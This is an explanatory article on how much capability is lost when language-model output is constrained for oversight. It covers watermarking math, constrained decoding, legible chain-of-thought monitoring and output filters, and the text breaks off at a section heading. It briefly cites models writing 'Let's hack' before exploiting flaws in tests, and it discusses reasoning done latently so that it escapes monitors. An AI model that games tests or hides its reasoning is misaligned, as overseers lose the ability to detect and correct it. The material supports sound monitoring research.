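# The Capability Cost of Constraining a Model's Output for Oversight

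## Four ways to restrict what a language model may write

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, for example by answering a question or finishing a half-written program. Developers limit what a model may write for many reasons, including oversight, which means finding out what an AI system is doing and stepping in when something goes wrong. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British government, counts auditing before release, monitoring during use and investigating incidents as parts of oversight.

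Four kinds of restriction recur in the research. Watermarks put a hidden statistical mark into the text. Required formats make a model answer in a fixed structure that a program can read. Legible reasoning keeps a model's written reasoning readable to an outsider. Output filters check a response and block it if it looks harmful. Each restriction limits what the model can write or what the user can see, so it may exclude a better answer. If the loss in quality is large, a developer in a competitive market has a reason to drop the restriction, so the size of the loss matters for safety as well as convenience.

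### From probabilities to text

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure for generating text. The model takes in every token so far, including the user's request, and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. A separate step draws one token at random according to the probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats until the draw yields a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length.

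A restriction that works by nudging the choice between tokens has more room to act when the probability is spread over many tokens. In an invented example, a model completing "For the holiday we went to the" gives "beach" a probability of 30%, "mountains" 20% and "coast" 10%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens, so the restriction has plenty of room. After "The chemical formula for water is H", nearly all the probability is on "2", which leaves almost none. Text like the formula is called low-entropy, because entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads. Code, formulas and drug names contain a lot of low-entropy text.

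How much room there is to choose among tokens depends on the model and its settings. Developers can raise the temperature to flatten the distribution over next tokens or lower it to sharpen it, and they can discard the least likely tokens before sampling. Dathathri and colleagues write that larger and more advanced models tend to have narrower distributions, and that training on human ratings can narrow them further. A result from a small 2023 model may therefore apply poorly to a stronger one.

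Drawing the next token is a separate step from calculating the probabilities, so a developer can change how tokens are drawn without retraining the model. Watermarks and constrained decoding both do this.

### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action. Users first obtained it by prompting a model to think out loud. Newer systems, known as reasoning models, are trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to write long stretches of reasoning, and are rewarded for the final result. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, stress that this reward normally ignores the reasoning. When training doesn't reward a model for making its reasoning look good, the model has less incentive to leave a bad intention out of it.

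The model also uses its chain of thought to compute. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which compute each next-token distribution by passing information upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it as a token and reads that token at the next step. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, like the partial products a person writes down in long multiplication, and any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through it.

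Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud, where a model writes its reasoning down even though it doesn't need to. On an easy task, the model may do the relevant part as latent reasoning, which is computation in its internal activations that never appears as text. On a task too hard to do silently, some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but a reader may not understand it, and it may not include the incriminating part. Korbak and colleagues are hopeful because models learn from human writing and by default use words in their ordinary sense.

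### Watermarks

A text watermark lets an overseer trace a passage to the model that wrote it. The best-known type is the green-list watermark, which *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks* (Ajith, Singh and Pruthi, 2023) describes. Before the model generates each token, a function uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The system adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, then samples as usual, so green tokens appear more often than they would by chance. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, 200 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 100 green ones, and a count of 140 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

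The bonus changes what the model writes because it makes a red token less likely to be chosen, even when that token would have been the best choice. A distortion-free watermark avoids this on average. SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind system that Dathathri and colleagues describe, draws candidate tokens from the unaltered distribution and picks one through a knockout tournament in which keyed random scores decide each match. Averaged over the secret key, the distribution of any single response is unchanged. Google uses the system on its Gemini models.

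In both designs the watermark acts at each token and does not change training, and the detector does not need to run the model. Without changing the text, a company could instead store every response and search for a match, or train a classifier to recognise machine-written prose. Dathathri and colleagues object that storage raises privacy problems and that classifiers perform inconsistently, wrongly flagging the writing of some groups, such as non-native speakers, more often. Any loss of quality from a watermark has to be weighed against those drawbacks.

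### Required formats and constrained decoding

Software that uses a model's answer usually needs it in a set structure such as JSON, which stores data in labelled fields. A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt. To ensure that the output is valid, the developer can also add constrained decoding. At each step, a program works out which tokens could still lead to valid JSON and sets the probability of all others to zero. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) treats the request and constrained decoding as separate sources of lost capability, and reports that the request caused most of the loss in the open-weight models tested.

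A fixed format lets an overseer check a model's output automatically. Suppose an AI agent must issue every action as a record with separate fields for the tool, the file and the amount of money. A few lines of code can then reject a forbidden file or a payment above a limit. If the agent wrote the same instruction in free prose, a person or a second model would have to interpret it.

Most structured output, though, exists for the convenience of software. Lee and colleagues call it the default interface between language models and other programs. In autumn 2023, Liu, Liu and colleagues surveyed employees of one large technology company who used its internal prototyping tool, asking where they wanted to constrain a model's output (*We Need Structured Output*, 2024). The 51 respondents, over half of them software engineers, supplied 134 use cases. About a quarter involved a standard or custom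 template, nearly as many involved a choice from a fixed list of options, and 16% involved valid JSON. Only 8% involved leaving out particular terms, items or actions, such as personal information. The benefits respondents described included less trial and error with prompts, less code for cleaning up answers and a better fit with existing products. Easing safety and privacy concerns was one of twelve benefits listed. The percentages are weak evidence about the whole industry because the respondents all worked for one firm, but the general pattern matches how developers present these tools. *Prompting Frameworks for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of such tools, describes even Guardrails, a package that runs checks and corrective actions on a model's output, as a way to impose structure and data types.

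Research on formats therefore bears on oversight by analogy. An experiment that has a model solve mathematics problems in JSON measures how much performance the model loses by giving machine-readable answers, and that loss should be much the same whoever reads them. The experiment does not measure how many bad actions a checker would have caught. Developers who use JSON get something they wanted anyway, so its popularity does not show that they would accept an equal loss for the sake of oversight.

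### Legible reasoning

Legible reasoning is a chain of thought that a person or a weaker model can read and follow. Overseers can use it to monitor the model. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text behind them. Korbak and colleagues cite cases where models that were about to exploit a flaw in a test wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning, which a monitor that saw only the actions could easily have missed. The broader property is monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which an observer can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

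Here the word "restriction" needs some care. Developers do not usually keep reasoning legible by blocking unreadable tokens. They keep it legible by how they train and build the model, and often by what they refrain from doing. Korbak and colleagues list several ways to lose it:

- Reinforcement learning that rewards only results may, at a large enough scale, let the text drift away from readable English.
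- Training that grades the reasoning directly, for instance for brevity or inoffensive wording, may produce a chain of thought that no longer reflects how the model reached its decision.
- An architecture that allows long latent reasoning may remove the need to write anything down.

A developer who avoids these things gives up any gains in speed, accuracy or even safety they would have brought. Korbak and colleagues and the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, both concede that grading the reasoning might make models safer even while making them harder to monitor.

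Bakker and Anwar (2026) also propose an active measure in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to publish independently verified figures for their models, including internal prototypes, on "opaque serial depth", which is roughly the length of the reasoning a model's architecture can carry out unseen.

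Legibility depends on several parts of a model's development, however. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces changes in two rough indicators of monitorability to pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and the use of model-written training data. One indicator is how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, which improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. A company could therefore lose some of its ability to monitor a model's reasoning through ordinary progress, without deciding to.

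### Output filters

An output filter is a separate classifier that blocks a response after reading it in full or stops it while it is being generated. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for AI agents, in which a monitor blocks actions before they cause harm, as a core approach. It reports that developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor. That model may read the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, so a filter's effectiveness can depend partly on legible reasoning.

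A filter doesn't change the model's next-token distribution, so a response that passes is exactly what the model would have written without it. But filtering requires computing for a second model, delays the response while that model checks it, and causes false refusals, in which the system refuses or blocks harmless requests. A stricter threshold catches more harmful responses but also stops more harmless ones. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when the model can easily generate another response. A coding agent can try again in seconds, but a person whose medical question is refused may leave.

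### What a penalty is, and its units

Lee and colleagues define the format tax as performance in free form minus performance under the format. The same subtraction serves for every restriction:

Penalty = performance without the restriction − performance with it, other things being equal.

A positive penalty is a loss, and a negative one means the restriction helped, which occasionally happens. For measures where higher is worse, such as delay or false refusals, the penalty is the increase.

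A drop in a test score can be stated in percentage points or as a share of the model's advantage over chance. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly without a watermark and 70% with one. Its score has dropped by 10 percentage points. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model's advantage over chance has shrunk from 30 points to 20, a loss of one third. Ajith and colleagues report their results on this second scale, so a reader who mistakes their percentages for percentage points will overestimate the drop.

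*Task accuracy* is the most common measure, because benchmarks with known answers are easy to score. *Judged quality*, rated by people or another language model, is used for writing, translation and other work with no single right answer. A judge may respond to appearance instead of content, so Lee and colleagues also had documents judged with the markup removed.

*Computing and delay* matter most when a developer can recover lost performance with more computing or time. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing overall. OpenAI calls this extra computing the monitorability tax. *False refusals* are measured as the share of harmless requests that get no proper answer.

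Studies most easily overlook the effect on *variety across responses*. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their watermark makes responses to the same prompt somewhat more alike, even in the setting that preserves the quality of each response. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, isolates the effect with prompts that have no wrong answers, such as "Pick a word". When the prompt also asked for JSON, the most popular word's share of the answers rose from 41% to 64%, a change that an accuracy test could not detect.

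There is no standard way to convert between these units, and reducing a loss in one can increase a loss in another. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy lost to formatting by letting the model answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second pass, but the second pass takes more computing and time. A finding of "no penalty" therefore applies only to what the researchers measured.

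### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The definition depends mainly on the phrase "other things being equal." The model has to stay the same, because two models differ in far more than their restrictions. Ajith and colleagues, for example, ran marked and unmarked versions of the same three models. The prompt has to stay the same too. To isolate constrained decoding, Lee and colleagues gave a model the same request for a format with the block on and off. Parikh tested the effect of the request instead, changing only the clause that named the format.

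A fair comparison also has to account for the strength of the oversight, which is easier to overlook. Any watermark looks harmless if it is faint enough, and the same numerical settings can produce a strong watermark in one scheme and a weak one in another. Ajith and colleagues therefore tuned each watermark to a common standard before comparing them. At their "moderate" level, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts has to catch 75% of watermarked passages 50 tokens long. Among the settings that met the standard, they chose the one that changed the model's text least. Filters could likewise be compared at the same share of harmful responses caught.

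A request for JSON sometimes yields broken JSON, so it is less useful to an overseer than constrained decoding. When an answer failed to parse, Lee and colleagues searched the raw text for it. That is sensible for measuring reasoning, but an automatic checker might have had to reject the same answer.

The conditions are hardest to meet for legible reasoning. Readability comes from training and architecture, so the legible model and the less legible one it is compared with are usually different models, and an unrestricted version of the legible model may never have existed. *Monitoring Monitorability* instead matches models on capability and compares how much compute each one needs. This gives a usable measure of the extra compute needed for a model that is easier to monitor, though the two models also differ in size, which may account for some of the difference.

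| Family | Where it acts | What the overseer gains | Natural unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | At each token, in the draw | Tracing text to a model | Judged quality and variety across responses |
| Required format | In the prompt and, with constrained decoding, at each token | Machine checking | Task accuracy |
| Legible reasoning | In training and architecture | Monitoring | Computing needed for the same capability |
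| Output filter | On the response, finished or in progress | Blocking | False refusals and delay |

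## What theory says a restriction must cost

Part of the capability loss from a restriction can be derived by arithmetic, without running a benchmark. If a restriction forbids some of what a model would have written, the probability of that text has to move to other text, and no engineering can reduce this shift below a minimum size. Theory also identifies the kinds of text whose quality is degraded most, and some computations that a model cannot do at all under a given format.

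### The smallest possible shift

Researchers often measure the gap between two probability distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. Let P be the model's original distribution and Q the restricted one. For each possible output x, take the logarithm of Q's probability divided by P's, then average these logarithms using Q's probabilities as weights:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x) / P(x)]

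The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as Q favours outputs that are unlikely under P. The unit is the nat when the divergence is calculated with natural logarithms. A divergence of one nat means, roughly, that a typical output of the restricted model is 2.7 times as likely with the restriction as without it.

Take a hard restriction, which permits only the outputs in some allowed set A. Write p(A) for the probability that the unrestricted model would have landed in A anyway. The gentlest way to enforce the rule is to delete everything outside A and scale up the rest by the same factor, 1/p(A), so that the allowed outputs keep their relative odds. The ratio Q/P is then 1/p(A) for every output that can still occur, and the average of its logarithm is simply

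KL(Q‖P) = −ln p(A)

Of all distributions confined to A, the rescaled distribution Q is the closest to the original P in KL divergence. This follows from an identity that *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses for its measurements. For any distribution R confined to A, KL(R‖P) = KL(R‖Q) − ln p(A). The term KL(R‖Q) is zero when R equals Q and positive otherwise, so any departure from simple rescaling increases KL(R‖P).

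In an invented example, a model completes "The company made a … profit" and gives "large" a probability of 0.60, "big" 0.20, "huge" 0.15 and "vast" 0.05. Banning "large" leaves the allowed words with a total probability p(A) of 0.40. Their individual probabilities rise to 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125, and the divergence is −ln 0.40, or 0.92 nats. Banning "vast" instead would give a divergence of only 0.05 nats, because the model rarely picks that word.

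A developer could enforce any rule by rejection sampling, which means letting the model write freely, discarding invalid outputs and trying again. The computing time this takes depends on the number of attempts, which averages 1/p(A), and the divergence is the logarithm of that average. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, write test scripts for the database program SQLite. Only 2 of 500 scripts fitted the required grammar. At that rate a valid script takes about 250 attempts, and the divergence is 5.5 nats.

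### What a green list costs

A green-list watermark makes some tokens more likely without forbidding any. It adds a bonus, δ, to each green token's score, which multiplies the token's probability by e^δ before all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. With δ = 2, the multiplier is about 7.4. If "big" and "vast" are green in the example, their combined probability rises from 25% to 71%, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.47 nats.

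| Word | Original | "Large" banned | "Big" and "vast" green, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | 0.60 | 0 | 0.23 |
| big | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| huge | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.06 |
| vast | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.14 |
| Divergence from the original | none | 0.92 nats | 0.47 nats |

Suppose the model is nearly certain of the next token, as in a chemical formula, and that token is on the red list, so the green tokens together have a probability of only 0.5%. The same bonus raises this to 3.6%, a KL divergence of 0.04 nats from the original distribution. The watermark then does little harm but also leaves little trace. A hard green list, which bans red tokens outright, would leave a strong trace, but the divergence would be 5.3 nats and the formula would almost always contain a wrong symbol. In low-entropy text, any bonus large enough to leave a strong trace therefore also does a lot of damage.

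A detector needs much more text when the signal is this weak. The standard test, which Ajith and colleagues give, takes the number of green tokens above what chance would produce and divides it by the standard deviation of the chance count, which is √T/2 for T tokens when half the vocabulary is green. If the detection threshold were a score of 4, unmarked text would reach it about once in 30,000 tries. With a gain of 46 percentage points of green probability on every token, as in the profit sentence, about 19 tokens would be enough to reach that score. With a gain of 3 points per token, as in the formula, it would take more than 4,000.

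Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs*, prove that the KL divergence for a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so it accumulates over a response. They also prove that detection requires some divergence. For any test, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate must add up to at least 1 − √(1 − e^(−KL)). With no divergence this minimum is 1, which a detector can achieve by ignoring the text. At 0.04 nats the minimum is still about 0.80, and at 4 nats it is below 0.01.

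Cai and colleagues then ask how to achieve a given increase in green tokens with the least distortion. The answer is to give every green token the same bonus at every step of a response, as the original green-list design does. But the right size of that bonus depends on the prompt. A question about the capital of the United Kingdom leaves the model less choice than a question about its favourite colour, so using the same bonus for all prompts marks some responses too faintly and distorts others more than necessary.

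*MorphMark* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that favors a weaker watermark wherever the green tokens hold less probability. This seems to conflict with the argument above, mostly because the paper measures strength differently, as the fraction of red probability that the watermark moves to green. A bonus of 2 moves about 62% of it in the profit sentence and about 3% in the formula, so by this measure a constant bonus already weakens the watermark in the way the theorem recommends.

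Whether a bonus changes the words depends on how the system picks each token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a bonus changes the output only if it lifts a green token above that one. In the profit sentence, "big" trails "large" by ln 3, or 1.1, so a bonus of 2 changes the word. In the formula, the most probable token leads by more than 5, so the same bonus changes nothing. Ajith and colleagues use this to explain why short answers generated with greedy decoding degraded less than they had expected.

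Their paper also describes a case where the harm does not average out. In a classification task, the prompt often ends in a fixed word such as "Answer:", and the previous token determines the green list, so every question gets the same list. If "Yes" is green and "No" is red, the watermark biases every answer towards "Yes" until the key is changed.

Cai and colleagues also warn about perplexity, which watermark studies often use to measure how surprising a text is to an evaluating model. They prove that a distorted model can score better on perplexity than the original. For example, a model that always wrote the single most likely text would score better, even though it had lost all its variety.

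### Watermarks that leave the average unchanged

Green-list watermarking changes the probabilities and then draws a token. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed leaving the probabilities alone and replacing the source of randomness in the draw. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes his method.

1. A function with a secret key turns the last few tokens into a random-looking number u between 0 and 1 for each token in the vocabulary.
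2. For each token the system computes −ln(u)/p, where p is the probability the model gave that token.
3. It writes the token with the smallest result.

In the profit sentence, suppose the key produces 0.50 for "large", 0.90 for "big", 0.30 for "huge" and 0.70 for "vast". The results, in that order, are 1.16, 0.53, 8.0 and 7.1, so the system writes "big", the word with the lowest result. A different key would produce different numbers and might lead to a different word.

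This procedure preserves the model's probabilities because each result behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. The chance that a given event comes first is its share of the total rate. The rates here add up to 1, so "large" comes first exactly 60% of the time over random keys. The technique is a form of the Gumbel-max trick, and *Mark My Words* (2023), a benchmark of watermarking schemes, presents it under that name.

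A detector with the key recomputes the numbers and looks up each token's number, u. Winning tokens tend to have numbers close to 1, so −ln(u) tends to be small for them. Kuditipudi and colleagues show that −ln(u) averages p, the token's probability, on marked text, compared with 1 on unmarked text. Each marked token therefore adds 1 − p to the signal on average, which is 0.80 for a "big" chosen at probability 0.20 and 0.005 for a digit chosen at 0.995.

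Cai and colleagues qualify the term "distortion-free" and would call these schemes "marginally" distortion-free, because they match the model's distribution only on average over keys. For any one key, the choice of token is deterministic. Its divergence from the original distribution is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the chosen token. Averaged over keys, this divergence equals the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is 1.06 nats in the profit sentence and about 0.03 in the formula. A user can't notice the difference from one response but may notice it by asking the same question repeatedly.

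Repetition can degrade even a single response. In Aaronson's version the numbers depend on the preceding tokens, so the same context produces the same numbers. Kuditipudi and colleagues asked Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, for lists of things such as films. Items in a list follow the same comma or line break, so when the numbers depended on only one preceding token, the lists began to repeat themselves. Using four preceding tokens greatly reduced the problem but did not always eliminate it. Aaronson's version is therefore not distortion-free by the strict definition, although each separate draw is.

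Christ, Gunn and Zamir fixed this by letting the amount of context vary. Their scheme, which Kuditipudi and colleagues also describe, derives the randomness for each block of text from the whole block before it. It lengthens each block until the text has enough empirical entropy that the same seed is very unlikely to recur. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) explains empirical entropy as the number of random bits needed to draw that particular text. The scheme offers undetectability, a stronger guarantee than an unchanged average. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) uses an analogous definition, under which no efficient test can tell marked from unmarked text without the detection key, provided the text contains enough entropy. Christ, Gunn and Zamir's guarantee covers many responses together, not only one. Their paper is purely theoretical.

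Kuditipudi and colleagues stopped using the context to choose the random numbers. Instead, the provider and the detector share one long secret sequence of random numbers, and each response uses a stretch of it from a random starting point. Repeating a comma therefore no longer brings back the same numbers. But the sequence is finite, so responses eventually overlap. To keep T responses of m tokens each practically independent of one another, the sequence's length must grow faster than m × T². A million responses of 500 tokens would need a sequence longer than 500 trillion numbers, and the detector has to search all of it. Their experiments mostly used sequences of length 256.

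Every design in this family involves a tradeoff. *Mark My Words* notes that with the key and the prompt fixed, the Gumbel method always produces the same output, and providers can avoid this only by varying the key material, which makes detection harder. SynthID-Text has a milder form of this tradeoff. Predictable text imposes a stricter limit. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that if a model's tokens are nearly certain, the false positive and false negative rates of any detector for a distortion-free watermark must add up to nearly 1, whatever the form of the key.

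They measure this predictability by averaging 1 − p over a text. The average was 0.67 for OPT-1.3B and 0.59 for LLaMA-7B, two models that only continue text, and about 35 tokens were enough for reliable detection. For Alpaca-7B, which was trained to follow instructions, the average was 0.28. Its responses had a median length near 100 tokens, and only about a quarter of them passed the test at the 1% level. Alpaca is the closest of the three to the assistants people use today, but stronger models tend to have narrower distributions, so even its figures may overstate how well a distortion-free watermark would work on a current system.

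### How blocking tokens distorts whole answers

A required format's grammar applies to the finished answer, but a constrained decoder has to choose one token at a time. If it deletes the invalid tokens at each step, the divergence over whole answers can be far above the minimum, which comes from rescaling the probabilities of complete valid answers.

Suppose a model gives opening token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1. Without constraints, it would go on to produce a valid answer 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Constrained decoding blocks neither token, because both can lead to a valid answer, so it picks A 90% of the time. Rejection sampling would instead give the exact conditional distribution. Valid answers that start with A have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that start with B have 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so A should open only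 about 9% of valid answers.

The smallest possible shift here is −ln 0.099, or 2.3 nats. Constrained decoding adds at least 1.8 nats more by getting the opening wrong. This extra shift does not improve validity, because both methods produce only valid answers.

Under the exact rule given by Park and colleagues, the probability of each next token should be proportional to P(token) × c(token), where c is the probability that the model, continuing freely from that token, would produce a valid output. They call c the expected future grammaticality. Constrained decoding in effect sets c to 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however improbable.

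They demonstrate the result by asking Mixtral, an open model, for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1. Unconstrained, it complied about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1, it complied only 30% of the time. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and once it wrote a 0, the grammar forced it to write four more.

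Calculating c exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation, which is out of reach for a neural network. Researchers have tried several approximations:

- Park and colleagues' own method, ASAp, starts as ordinary constrained decoding and remembers which openings led to dead ends. It reaches the exact distribution in the limit, but in some tests it had barely moved closer after 2,000 samples.
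- Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues take a valid answer, cut it at a random point and let a constrained decoder write a new ending. They then keep the new version or the old one by a rule that compares how likely each is under the original model and under the rewriting step. Each round brings the result closer to the exact distribution, and every intermediate answer is valid.
- A third method, sequential Monte Carlo, develops many partial answers side by side. According to *TreeCoder* (2025), it suits parallel hardware but takes more memory.

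*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) ranks several of these methods by how far they go back after an error. Constrained decoding goes back one token, ASAp returns to the beginning, and the paper's own method usually goes back to a recent point where the model's prediction was uncertain. Going back further generally brings the output closer to the exact distribution but takes longer, so a developer can choose how much distortion to accept in exchange for faster generation.

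All of this concerns only the decoder. Asking for a format changes the model's distribution before decoding begins, and correcting the sampling cannot undo that larger part of the loss. In the open-weight models that Lee and colleagues tested, the format request lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, against 1.6 for blocking tokens.

### Formats that leave no room to think

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove in *CRANE* that a format permitting only the final answer, such as a bare "yes" or "no", limits which problems a model can solve. Even a perfect sampler would not remove this further loss of capability.

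The theorem assumes a transformer with a fixed number of layers, arithmetic precision that grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length, deterministic decoding, and a finite set of permitted outputs. Under those conditions, a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce everything the model does, however long the input. Each gate in the circuit only checks whether enough of its inputs are on. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve.

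Some simple-sounding problems appear to lie outside TC⁰, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. If a model restricted to bare answers could solve this problem for networks of every size, TC⁰ would equal NL, a class that contains it, and most specialists believe the two differ. The limit disappears if the model can write enough tokens before answering. Banerjee and colleagues draw on work by Merrill and Sabharwal, who showed that a suitably built transformer can simulate t steps of any computer program by writing about t tokens.

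A model keeps the full power of an unrestricted model if the format lets it reason freely before requiring a strict answer. The *CRANE* decoder, which applies the grammar only between special markers, improved accuracy in its authors' tests.

The theorem covers only formats with finitely many valid outputs, so it does not show that output formats in general make models less capable. Banerjee and colleagues leave open the infinite case, which includes JSON schemas with a free-text field. A reasoning field placed before the answer would give the model the working space it otherwise lacks. The result also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it does not give the input size at which a particular model starts to fail. The proof that writing helps relies on a specially constructed transformer, which training may never produce.

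The same reasoning gives a rough limit on how much an ordinary transformer can compute without its chain of thought. Whenever information passes from one token to a later one, it also moves up a layer. A model with 100 layers can therefore carry out at most about 100 steps that each depend on the one before, between reading a question and writing the first token of its reply, however long the question is. Each token it writes allows about 100 more.

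Many tasks need less depth than they seem to, because their parts can be done in parallel, just as several people can each add up one section of a long column of figures. Other tasks have no known shortcut. If the task is to scramble a number with a fixed formula, then scramble the result, and so on 10,000 times, each step needs the result of the one before it. A 100-layer model cannot finish this task without writing intermediate results into its text. This argument fails for architectures such as looped transformers, which send internal activations through the same layers again.

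In Banerjee and colleagues' construction, the reasoning uses only a fixed, finite list of symbols, each with a definite meaning, and this is enough to carry out any program whose running time grows moderately with the input. Requiring a model to reason in a set notation that people can read therefore need not make any such problem unsolvable. It may make the reasoning longer, and a trained model may handle the notation badly, which only experiments can establish.

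### Distance from the original is not loss of ability

Banning "large" in the profit sentence produces a divergence of 0.92 nats whether or not "large" was a good choice, because the formula doesn't depend on which outputs are right. Suppose the four words were answers to a question. If "large" is correct, the ban lowers accuracy from 60% to zero. If the second word is correct, the ban raises accuracy from 20% to 50%.

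The KL divergence limits how much harm a restriction can do. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, no event can change in probability by more than √(KL/2). At 0.04 nats, accuracy on that token can fall by at most 14 percentage points. The limit stops being useful after about 50 such tokens, because the total divergence reaches 2 nats and the limit rises to 100 points.

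Staying close to the model's distribution helps when the model is right. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 programs per problem with ASAp and with ordinary constrained decoding. On one string-processing problem, ASAp quickly approached the exact distribution and produced 1,588 correct programs, while ordinary constrained decoding produced 12. On another, ASAp converged slowly and produced 69 correct programs, while ordinary constrained decoding happened to favour the model's most likely output and produced 363. Over the whole set, the two methods solved nearly the same problems, and Park and colleagues conclude that ASAp had no strong effect on solving tasks.

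A restriction can also prevent errors. Banerjee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct translate short arguments into formal logic for a theorem prover. Without constraints, 57% of its translations were well-formed enough for the prover to run, and 32% were correct. A grammar that blocked invalid formulas but allowed reasoning in comments raised those figures to 86% and 39%. The grammar moved the model far from its original distribution, because the blocked tokens had held a good deal of probability, but much of what it removed was broken syntax.

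## Experiments on watermarked text

Only experiments can show how much ability a model loses when its output is watermarked. Researchers can easily test this by running the same model on the same prompts with and without the watermark. Published estimates of the loss range from negligible to more than 96%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the strength of the watermark and in how quality is measured.

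### Perplexity and the first estimates

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the green-list watermark and described its effect on text quality as negligible. They gave OPT-1.3B the openings of about 500 news-like web pages and had it write roughly 200 more tokens for each. A larger model from the same family scored the results by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the scoring model gives each token. Predictable text has low perplexity, which is treated as a sign of better quality. Stronger watermarks tended to raise perplexity, but a moderate one was easy to detect. With half the vocabulary green and a bonus of 2, the detector caught 98.4% of the marked texts.

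Perplexity is a poor measure of truth, because a false sentence can consist entirely of likely words. For a sample prompt about the Bee Gees, the unmarked continuation credited the band with "Don't Stop Believing", a song by Journey, and the marked one credited them with a 1990 album called "Spirits of the Century", which they never made. The marked text had the lower, and therefore better, perplexity, at 1.93 against 3.15.

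Kirchenbauer and colleagues also proved a loose limit on the damage. At the settings above, it guarantees only that the average surprise per token, −ln p, is at most 4.2 times its value without the watermark.

Perplexity nevertheless became the standard measure. *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) lists 14 watermarking algorithms whose effect on text completion was measured with perplexity, and one whose effect was measured with a GPT-4 score. *Mark My Words* tried perplexity but dropped it because it favours repetitive text.

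### Asking a model which text is better

Singh and Zou (2023), in *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking*, used a language model to compare the texts instead. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, continued 1,003 openings from encyclopaedia articles, news stories and scientific abstracts, with and without a green-list watermark. GPT-3.5-Turbo read the two texts in each pair in random order, scored both on seven criteria and gave an overall verdict. It preferred the unmarked text 67.4% of the time and the marked text 25.5%, and called the rest ties.

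The bonus in that test was 4, which multiplies a green token's odds by about 55. At a bonus of 2, the detector still worked and the judge had much more trouble telling the texts apart. The watermarked texts lost most on coherence, depth and use of examples. The judge gave both texts the same score for accuracy in over half the pairs, which Singh and Zou take as a sign that watermarking preserved accuracy. This is weak evidence because GPT-3.5-Turbo had no reference text to check the facts against.

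A small neural network trained to tell marked from unmarked text without the key was right 71% of the time, so the watermark changes the text in a consistent way. That change may not make the text worse, because a network could learn to detect a harmless change of style just as easily.

Singh and Zou's most puzzling result came from the distortion-free watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues. The judge preferred the unmarked text by 67.5% to 25.3%, almost the same margin as before. If every marked response followed the model's own distribution, a judge that saw enough pairs should have split its votes about evenly. Singh and Zou used a single key with a sequence of 256 random numbers, so the gap could come from that key, from numbers repeating in long texts, or from a difference in sampling settings between the two versions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Generating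 text with this watermark also took 15 to 20 times as long.

### Why strength has to be equal

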